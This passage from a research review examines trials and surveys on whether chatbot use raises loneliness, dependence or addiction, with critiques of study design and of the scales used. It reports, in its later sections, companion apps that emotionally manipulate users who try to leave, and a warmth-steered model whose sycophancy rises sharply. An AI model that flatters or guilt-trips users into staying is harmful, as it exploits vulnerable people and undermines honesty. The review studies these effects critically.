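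Some people in the French control group, who carried on as usual, were already using chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the control group spent as much time on word games as the other group spent with the chatbot, so a difference between them couldn't come merely from time spent typing. In a University of British Columbia trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Without the journal group, readers might have concluded that the chatbot was harmful, when it was only less helpful than a person.

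Assigned use also differs from chosen use. Someone who has to confide in a chatbot every day may find it a chore, or may keep returning to a problem she would otherwise have dropped. Fréget and colleagues identified this kind of rumination in advance as a possible harm of the conversations. If people who seek out chatbots react more strongly to them, a trial on the whole population will also understate the effect on actual users. Researchers could check this by asking people before the trial how much they want to use a chatbot, then comparing the effects on keen and reluctant participants.

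### Trials that change how the chatbot behaves

Trials that compare versions of a chatbot, like the one by Kirk and colleagues, are the best way to find out whether sycophancy or warmth does harm, but they don't show the effect of chatbot use itself. If all the participants are lonelier after a month, the cause could be the chatbots or something else, such as the time of year.

Researchers often try to fill this gap by comparing heavy users of the chatbot with light users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on the trial by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, which randomly assigned participants a version of the chatbot but let them decide how long to talk. A link between minutes and loneliness in that trial is as open to selection bias as it would be in a survey, because people having a lonely month may talk for longer.

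Adjusting for usage time can also bias a randomized comparison. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), another account of this trial, reports that voice users did better than text users "when controlling for usage duration". But being assigned voice or text may have affected how long people used the chatbot. If so, voice users who spent twenty minutes a day on it may be different kinds of people from text users who did the same.

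In the same trial, the researchers measured loneliness at the start, but they took the "initial" measurements of two other moderators, emotional dependence and problematic use, at the end of the first week. By then the chatbot might already have changed both. So when *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that people with high initial dependence improved more with an engaging voice than with text, "high initial dependence" may partly reflect a strong reaction to the chatbot in week one.

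### Trials that take the chatbot away

Researchers can study existing users by paying some of them to stop, as others have done with social media. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. The one-day group was the control. Having this group give up assistants too made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected, and reduced the risk that one group would drop out more than the other.

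Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result is more about AI assistance in general than companionship. It also applies only to people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excludes the most dependent users, the people this debate is mostly about.

Taking a chatbot away doesn't necessarily reverse the effects of introducing it. Someone who has asked ChatGPT everything for three years may have lost the habit of asking colleagues, and two weeks may not be enough to restore it. A dependent user might also feel worse at first because she misses the chatbot, even if it had been harming her. In this trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, while hours of daily use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded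 in people's routines over time. But early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since they chose when to sign up.

### People who leave and effects that last

Every study that follows people over time loses some of them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and only 439 (37%) came back a year later. In the year-long panel on companionship and loneliness, 979 of 2,149 people completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost. If the people a chatbot harmed most are the most likely to stop answering, researchers will underestimate the harm. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by two points in half its users and doesn't change it in the rest, so the average increase is one point. If half of the harmed users drop out and everyone else stays, the average increase among those who remain is 0.67 points.

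Dropout is especially a problem in trials when one group loses more people than the other, because the groups are then no longer alike. Zhao and colleagues surveyed their participants again two weeks after the trial ended, and the two-week group was still less lonely than the controls, by 0.16 standard deviations. But 76% of the two-week group answered that survey (233 of 306), compared with 66% of the controls (209 of 319).

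One check is to discard people from the group with the higher response rate until the two groups' rates match. Fréget and colleagues planned this for their own trial. Researchers remove the loneliest people first and recalculate the effect, then start again and remove the least lonely, which gives a worst-case range. In the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, that would mean discarding about 14% of the two-week group's respondents. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move the group's average by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction, more than the effect itself. Adjusting for starting scores would narrow the range, but the follow-up result is clearly less secure than the result from the two weeks of abstinence.

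The follow-up also leaves it unclear how long the effect lasts. The two-week group said they were still using AI less than the controls, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. If the two-week group was using AI less, their lower loneliness might reflect their current behaviour more than any lasting change.

This matters most for claims about traits, because a questionnaire on the last day can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing state. To show that a trait has changed, researchers need to find the difference repeatedly, preferably including months after participants stop using the chatbot. A trial lasting a few weeks can't show that by itself.

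### How many people a trial needs

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If N people split equally between two groups, the standard error of the effect size d, which measures its random variation from one trial to the next, is about 2/√N. To reach 80% power at the customary 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Therefore

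N = (2 × 2.8 / d)² ≈ 31.4 / d²

An average effect of d = 0.2 needs about 784 people.

Testing amplification means subtracting one effect from another. Suppose researchers divide the participants into a lonelier half and a less lonely half. They estimate each effect from only half the people, which makes it less precise, and subtracting one from the other adds the two errors together. The standard error doubles to 4/√N, so for a difference D between the two effects

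N = (4 × 2.8 / D)² ≈ 125.4 / D²

Detecting a difference of 0.2, such as an effect of 0.1 in the less lonely half and 0.3 in the lonelier half, requires about 3,136 people. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 12,500.

The same formulas give the smallest effects that particular trials could reliably detect from a simple comparison of final scores:

| Trial | People compared | Average effect | Difference between halves |
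|---|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| UBC, chatbot and journal groups | about 197 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Fréget and colleagues, as planned | 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Fréget and colleagues calculated the same 0.06 in advance for the French trial. They planned for 10,000 people and expected a fifth to drop out. If one of the smaller trials doesn't find that lonely people react differently, that is very weak evidence that they don't.

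Researchers can reduce these sample sizes. If starting scores correlate with final scores at 0.7, adjusting for them roughly halves the number of people needed, from 784 to about 400. Dividing people into halves by loneliness also discards information. Using their full scores instead cuts 3,136 to about 2,000, if the effect rises steadily with loneliness and loneliness follows a bell curve. Repeated surveys also help, and they partly explain how Zhao and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.10.

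The measured effect shrinks when participants don't follow their assignment. If 80% of the chatbot group and 20% of the control group have the daily conversations, comparing the groups as assigned shows only 60% of the conversations' effect. A true effect of 0.2 would appear as 0.12, and the trial would need nearly three times as many people to detect it. Excluding participants who didn't follow their assignment would be worse, because they probably differ from those who did.

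### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would include both people who rarely use chatbots and people who already use them heavily. Before the trial, researchers would measure loneliness, narcissism and the need for reassurance several times over a few months. They would then randomly assign each person to a warm and agreeable chatbot, a blunter version of the same one, or no chatbot.

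The researchers would also preregister which trait they expect to change the effect, on what scale, and how big a difference would matter. They would follow everyone for at least a year, including those who stop using the chatbot, and test them again some months after access ends. To detect a difference of 0.1 between high and low scorers in any comparison of two groups, they would need nearly 19,000 people to finish the study.

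The French trial comes closest to telling the three apart. It had a very large sample, a control group and a planned comparison between people who scored below 5 on a 3-to-9 loneliness scale and those who scored higher. But it surveyed people only twice, 28 days apart, it was not designed to measure personality, and participants chose their own chatbot.

A full version of the trial may never happen. Few people would give up chatbots for a year, and an ethics committee might well refuse to let researchers give lonely or unstable people a flattering one for that long. Researchers could more realistically offer some existing users a blunter chatbot, pay others to cut down, and compare everyone by what they were offered. The measured effects would then be smaller, so the trial would need still more participants. Even 19,000 people would include only about 19 with a vulnerability that affects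 one in a thousand, so evidence on rare illnesses such as psychosis will have to come mainly from health records.

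## What counts as dependence on a chatbot

Many existing questionnaires come close to counting everyone who relies on ChatGPT at work as dependent. A questionnaire that did so would make even a trial with 19,000 people of little use. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies, found that researchers use "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" for overlapping and sometimes quite different things. Several of the studies also measured something other than what the researchers had set out to study.

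### From habit to addiction

A habit is something a person does regularly without much thought. A man who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every evening has a habit, but if the service went down he would open a cookbook. Practical reliance means doing noticeably worse without the chatbot. A programmer who works much more slowly during an outage relies on it, but she may feel no attachment to it.

Psychologists use "attachment" to mean something narrower than fondness. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, gives the four classic signs: people want to stay close to the attachment figure, turn to it when upset, draw confidence from it to explore the world, and feel distress when separated from it. A woman might feel all of this towards her Replika and still calm down by ringing her sister. She would be emotionally dependent if she needed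 the chatbot for comfort because little else worked. A widower who can't settle at night without his companion app, and panics when it won't load, is dependent in this sense. But if he talks to it for twenty minutes, sleeps well and still sees his friends, his use isn't problematic.

A student who chats with a bot until three in the morning throughout exam season, misses lectures and fails to cut down has problematic use, even if she stops easily in the holidays. Addiction is more severe and lasts longer. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reserves the term "addiction" for a persistent pattern with loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal (distress on stopping) and continued use despite harm. A man who has lost two jobs over his nightly chatbot conversations, feels wretched whenever he stops and always goes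 back would probably meet this definition.

People don't necessarily pass through these conditions in order. The programmer could wreck her marriage by working with her chatbot until dawn every night, yet never become attached to the chatbot. Vasiliu arranges the more serious conditions as a pyramid, with problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the top. But Vasiliu says dependence doesn't necessarily involve loss of control or clear impairment, so the widower would count as dependent without meeting the criteria for problematic use.

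At least one questionnaire, the LLM-D12, separates practical from emotional dependence. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) prints the English items, some of which measure "instrumental dependency" (such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions") and others "relationship dependency". In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), both scores tended to rise with frequency of use, but people who used a chatbot several times a day differed from those who used one less than daily only in instrumental dependency. Frequency of use is therefore a poor measure of emotional dependence. Researchers can add the two scores into a single total, which hides the distinction.

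### Six components of behavioural addiction

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity instead of a substance. The two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, both include gambling disorder, and the ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder. Neither includes a disorder of chatbot use.

Researchers often divide behavioural addictions into six components. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes a study that found all six in a set of 318 online posts. The table lists them beside harmless behaviour that could produce the same questionnaire answers.

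| Component | What the teenagers described | Harmless behaviour that might look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Growing attachment to chatbots in place of people | Thinking about a chatbot all day because your job involves one |
| Mood change | Turning to a chatbot when stressed or lonely | Using it as you would a diary or a favourite album |
| Tolerance | Needing more and more use to feel satisfied | Using it more as you discover what it can do |
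| Withdrawal | Feeling sad, anxious or incomplete without it | Worrying about a deadline during an outage |
| Conflict | Wanting to continue while feeling bad about overuse | Feeling guilty because your teacher disapproves of AI |
| Relapse | Trying to stop, then returning days or weeks later | Giving it up on principle, then needing it for work |

Finding all six somewhere in 318 posts doesn't show that any one teenager had all six.

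Most scales turn components like these into statements that people rate. The PUCAI-6, developed by Hu and colleagues, covers preoccupation, mood regulation, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and loss of control, which replaces relapse. People rate each of its six items from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). A translator who works with a chatbot all day might answer 5 for preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal, and 1 for everything else. A student might answer 5 for loss of control, conflict and withdrawal, and 1 for the rest. Both would score 18 out of 30, although only the student clearly has a problem.

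Some items are also worded so that people may agree with them without being dependent. One statement in the AI chatbot dependence scale is "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable". Many people with a report due the next day would agree. A generally anxious person might agree too, and would say much the same about losing her phone. A survey could then link anxiety to chatbot dependence mainly because anxious people agree with statements about anxiety. Another set of items in the review of 37 studies combines "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Someone who has merely stopped using search engines would agree with the last item.

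The Dependence on Artificial Intelligence scale is built around five themes, including "seeking external validation". If researchers used it to show that dependent users crave validation, they would partly be measuring the same thing twice. Five other studies in the review used this scale.

Other teams adapted their questions from scales for smartphones, social media and fast food. Vasiliu warns that this can be circular. If researchers write their questions from a list of addiction symptoms, high scores can't show that heavy chatbot use is an addiction rather than something else. Such questions can also miss emotional dependence. Someone who has come to prefer a chatbot to her friends may feel no conflict about it and no urge to use the chatbot more. Only three of the 37 studies measured problematic use as an emotional bond.

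### Liking and wanting

Some researchers look for an earlier sign of dependence, a gap between liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments on rats that separated them. Researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of the rats' brains involved in reward. The rats stopped wanting food and never again ate or drank of their own accord, but they still liked it, licking their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths.

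Robinson and Berridge think addiction develops when repeated drug use makes a vulnerable person's dopamine system more reactive for months or years, so that reminders of the drug set off stronger wanting even if the pleasure stays the same or fades. They cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more while liking it as much as before. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose too weak to feel and another for a placebo. They pressed the cocaine button more often, while insisting that both were worthless.

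A gap between wanting and liking is worrying because people normally lose interest in things they no longer enjoy. Someone whose wanting grows as the pleasure fades has lost that safeguard. Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs. They later extended it to some behavioural addictions, largely because brain scans of compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people treated for compulsive sexual behaviour showed similar reactions to cues, but they offer no such evidence for chatbots.

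In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot after each conversation, and wanting by how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended. Liking and wanting both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. A further 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of "dependency formation".

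Wanting rose while liking fell in nearly a quarter of the participants, but this doesn't show that they were becoming dependent. Wanting rose in about 68% of all participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would show both, which is more than the share observed. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence, because the warm chatbots produced this combination more often than the cold ones did.

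Sadness is also an uncertain measure of wanting. The cocaine users pressed their button without any conscious desire for it, and people can be sad to leave a holiday cottage without feeling driven to return. In the trial, sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They were more concerned because participants felt less understood by the chatbot over time.

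### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers are repeating a mistake from earlier moral panics about new technologies. At least four teams had already built scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues say that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning before calling a behaviour addictive, and that studies of chatbots haven't provided it. They fear that calling chatbot use an addiction will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

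Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 narrative review of 12 studies on robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan, they accept that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but think the studies don't establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review isn't exhaustive, and the team had to recheck every source because the original search records hadn't survived. It identifies gaps in the evidence, but it can't rule out that some people are addicted.

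De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, disagrees about attachment, arguing that users of AI companions show all four signs of it. But the evidence for each sign comes largely from different people: interviewees and survey respondents for closeness, Reddit posters for separation distress, experiment participants for comfort, and students and teenagers for confidence in the rest of life. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for confidence is the weakest. Someone who seeks comfort from a chatbot may not draw confidence from it, so researchers still need to look for all four signs in the same users.

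Those who study chatbot addiction reply that caution has risks too. Shen (2026) agrees that researchers shouldn't treat everyday behaviour as an illness, but warns against leaving real problems undiagnosed. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the psychiatric researchers Treuer and Incze (2026) propose a behavioural addiction framework for chatbots and argue that vulnerable people can be harmed without any intoxicating substance. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* says that a high score indicates growing risk and isn't a diagnosis. That reasonably defends the scale's purpose, but not its cut-off. The paper counts the top quarter of scores as high, so about a quarter of its sample would be classed as high risk even if everyone in it were fine.

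Some chatbot users show signs of real impairment. Vasiliu cites a survey of 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam in which compulsive use was associated with anxiety, burnout and poor sleep. In *On the Dark Side of AI Companions*, Fröbel, Louis and Kenning (2026) surveyed 280 Replika users and 274 Character.AI users. Those who reported less control over their use also reported more pathological use. But using the chatbot to manage one's mood was not reliably linked to loss of control once the researchers accounted for how strongly people preferred the chatbot. This suggests that scales shouldn't give mood change the same weight as loss of control. All three samples were surveyed only once, so the results can't show which problem came first.

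Vasiliu also describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play an idol he admired. He went on to create five virtual lovers based on her and spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and ruled out romance, and he improved over the next ten days. Since he improved without giving up the chatbot, the romantic role-play may have been more of a problem than chatbot use as such. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues are probably right that nobody has established that chatbot addiction exists, but the chatbot use of people like this man is a problem whether or not it is ever officially called an addiction.

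### Grief when a chatbot changes

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than the previous model. De Freitas and colleagues examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

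These are percentages of posts, not users. People who didn't mind the change had less reason to write about it, and Reddit attracts unusually keen users, so the study can't show how common the distress was.

Vasiliu compares the Replika users' reactions to withdrawal. But they could still talk to Replika at any hour, so they weren't going without a chatbot. A drinker who runs out of whisky can get relief from gin, whereas someone whose dog has died isn't consoled by the offer of another dog. Saying that a chatbot has become someone else sounds more like bereavement. De Freitas also describes a survey in which Replika users imagined losing various things. They expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, car or game character, and less only than a pet, although they didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed. (People are not always good at predicting their own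 grief.)

Yet part of the distress may have been craving for a lost reward, because erotic role-play disappeared overnight and ChatGPT users lost some of the praise they were used to. Researchers could test this by giving some users the old feature with a new personality and others the old personality without the feature. If craving were the main cause, the first group should feel better than the second. Without such a test, ordinary loss explains more of what users wrote, but some may well have had both reactions. Withdrawal wouldn't settle the argument about addiction anyway, because people can become addicted to drugs such as cocaine that cause only weak withdrawal, as Robinson and Berridge point out.

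OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users missed, for paying subscribers within days and retired it from ChatGPT only in February 2026. That retirement might be a better test, because users knew the date in advance and researchers could have questioned them beforehand. The posts De Freitas studied end months before the retirement.

Some users may find it distressing to end a chat because they feel bad for the chatbot. De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who stays out of guilt would truthfully report that she finds it hard to stop, even if she neither enjoys the conversation nor craves more of it.

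De Freitas suspects that the grief comes from both the design of the apps and the people who use them, who may have fewer friends offline. Reddit posts can't show how much each contributes, because nobody measured how lonely or easily attached the writers were before they started using chatbots.

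## Trials that assigned people to use chatbots for weeks

At least six research teams have assigned people to talk to a chatbot for two to five weeks. The first results came in spring 2025, from a trial by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*) and a smaller one by Microsoft (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*).

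| Trial | People | Length | Assigned use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | At least 5 minutes a day with ChatGPT | Other versions and topics |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 finished | 5 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day on social or emotional matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi | Using AI and the internet as usual |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day with Replika | Word games |
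| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday with a warm or cold chatbot | Other versions and topics |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Daily texts with a supportive chatbot | Texting a fellow student, or a journal |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | At least one personal conversation a day | Carrying on as usual |

### Loneliness in people assigned to a chatbot

The French trial gives the clearest evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, describes a representative sample of the French population. Fréget and colleagues found that a month of daily conversations raised loneliness and depressed mood and lowered life satisfaction, compared with carrying on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, the chatbot group also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends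 and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

A simple comparison in a trial of this size could reliably detect an average effect of d = 0.05, a quarter of what Cohen called small, so a statistically significant effect needn't be large. To explain the result, Fréget suggested in an interview with Osmonbekov that some conversations with AI may feed rumination or old grievances and make people a little less keen to see or ring their friends. One conversation a day leaves people plenty of time for friends, so the chatbot probably didn't displace friends just by taking up their time.

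The control group in the French trial had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of confiding in a chatbot from the effect of dwelling on one's personal life every day for a month. Doing so might make people lonelier even if they confided in a diary instead.

The UBC trial comes closer, because one of its comparison groups wrote about their day without a chatbot. The researchers set up the chatbot, Sam, to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend might. For two weeks, students exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day with Sam or with a fellow student (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Loneliness fell by around nine percent among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who texted Sam ended the trial as lonely as those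 who wrote about their day, although chatting left them in a less negative mood than writing did.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks people also need the chance to give support, and the students did express less empathy to Sam than to one another. Another possible explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova notes that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, and that a third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end. Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying pairs who text each other but can never meet. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are.

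*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no significant difference between Replika users and word-game players in loneliness, social health (a broad measure of how people feel about their relationships and social life) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Participants did their assigned activity an average of 6.6 days a week, with daily screenshots as proof. But only 155 people finished, so a simple comparison of final scores could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger.

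After one week, though, the Replika users had a stronger desire to connect with others than the word-game players did, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was similar after two weeks and had gone by the end of the third. On this scale, people report whether they want someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A higher score could mean that using Replika made people more interested in company or that it made them feel lonelier.

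### Why the loneliness results differ

Much of the disagreement could come from sample size. If daily use raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, the French trial would almost certainly detect it. The Replika trial and UBC's comparison of Sam with the journal would each detect it only about one time in ten using a simple comparison of final scores. Their null results are therefore weak evidence against a small harm, though they count against a large one.

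Zhao and colleagues found an effect of about this size in the opposite direction when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Participants also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They reported asking others for help with things they would normally have given to AI. Since 84.4% of them used AI mostly for productivity, rumination is unlikely to explain their improvement. Chatbots may therefore increase loneliness both by keeping people occupied with their troubles and by removing small reasons to talk to someone.

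The results also depend on when researchers ask people how lonely they feel. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after a 15-minute conversation with an empathetic, upbeat chatbot, about as much as after talking to a person. A helpful chatbot without the empathy had a smaller effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. People also felt less lonely after each conversation when they had one every day for a week. The French result is compatible with this, because someone can feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month if she has seen less of her friends.

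A longer study of Replika is harder to reconcile with the French result. PsyPost reports that Replika users were less lonely and less socially anxious than a comparison group after one, three and five months, although both groups started out equally lonely. The researchers also encouraged teachers to communicate more with participants and attend to their psychological needs, so it is harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Still, a chatbot's effect on loneliness may depend on where people use it and what other support they have.

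### Voice, text and topic

In their trial, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice, or talked to a more expressive one. Some could discuss whatever they liked, while others got a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

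The main findings changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage shrank with heavy use. They also reported that personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. Early press accounts drew on this version. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. People who cite the trial as evidence that voice chatbots protect users are relying on a conclusion the researchers have since dropped.

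The first version's adjustment for daily use may explain the change, because the mode affected how long people used ChatGPT. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. Six minutes a day was therefore typical for the expressive voice but above average for text, so someone who typed for that long was probably keener than most of the text group. If keener users tend to be more dependent, comparing people with equal minutes makes voice look protective even if it has no effect.

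With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Large differences between voice and text are therefore unlikely at this level of use, but small ones are possible.

The revised version still links heavier voluntary use to consistently worse outcomes, whatever condition people were in, but this could easily be selection.

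The trial can't show the overall effect of using ChatGPT either, because it had no group without a chatbot. In the first version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that loneliness and time with real people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT without that comparison, and Fang and colleagues point to holidays and the season as possible causes.

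### Adjusting the warmth of a chatbot

Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth of their chatbot in steps. They called this quality "relationship-seeking", and it covers jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of interest in building a relationship.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, and thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. From these they calculated a further list of numbers, a steering vector, that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer:

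new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

A λ of 1 adds the whole vector and gives the warmest chatbot in the trial, 0 leaves the model unchanged, and −1 subtracts the vector and gives a cold, formal chatbot. Each participant got one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month. In a separate test with 297 people, higher settings came across as steadily more relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence.

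Developers usually control a chatbot's style with written instructions, but a user can override these by asking for a different style. In simulated conversations, such requests shifted the style of chatbots with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the style of strongly steered chatbots by less than a quarter of a point. Participants in the trial therefore probably couldn't change their assigned chatbot's style by asking.

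However, steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score on a standard test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People may have been responding to the warm chatbot's agreement as much as to its warmth.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

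On scales from 0 to 100, people rated warm chatbots (λ above 0) an average of 7.40 points more engaging and 5.44 points more likeable than cold ones (λ below 0), but not more helpful. The difference in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, as people gradually found the warm chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A developer who relies on first-conversation ratings will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later.

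By contrast, warmth increased attachment. It raised separation distress, the sadness people felt when the week's conversations ended, by 6.04 points. This distress grew over the month in all groups, and faster with warmer chatbots. People also felt better understood by the warm chatbots, by 10.34 points, although that feeling declined over time. Warm chatbots raised people's reported likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.83 points, and talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 7.50 points.

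Engagement, attachment and future demand all peaked at λ = 0.5, not at the most relationship-seeking setting, perhaps because that version's effusive emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at λ = 0.28. If so, ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment. But the estimate depends on another AI model's scores for single replies, so it is only a rough guide to how warm the products feel over a month.

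Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that didn't depend on questionnaires. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, unpaid. Overall, 44% did so. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but the average rate didn't differ significantly between warm and cold chatbots, because many people said goodbye to the coldest one too. Some people may also have said goodbye only to be polite. The goodbyes therefore give weaker support than the questionnaires to the idea that warmth creates attachment.

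This extra attachment did not bring better wellbeing. Warm and cold chatbots left people with the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness and social ties, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Unlike the null results of the smaller trials, these estimates are precise enough to make even modest benefits or harms of warmth unlikely over four weeks. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit faded over the month.

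Personal conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than policy debates did, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether personal conversations had caused harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in another trial who had only one session. People who had discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off than the single-session group, while those who had debated policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations are more a missed opportunity than a source of harm. But people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and it would be surprising if a month of debating British policy improved emotional health, so the difference between the trials may have some other cause.

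### The 23% with a "dependency" profile

The trial's most alarming finding is that 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues identified them by estimating two trends for each person over the month, one in liking and one in weekly sadness.

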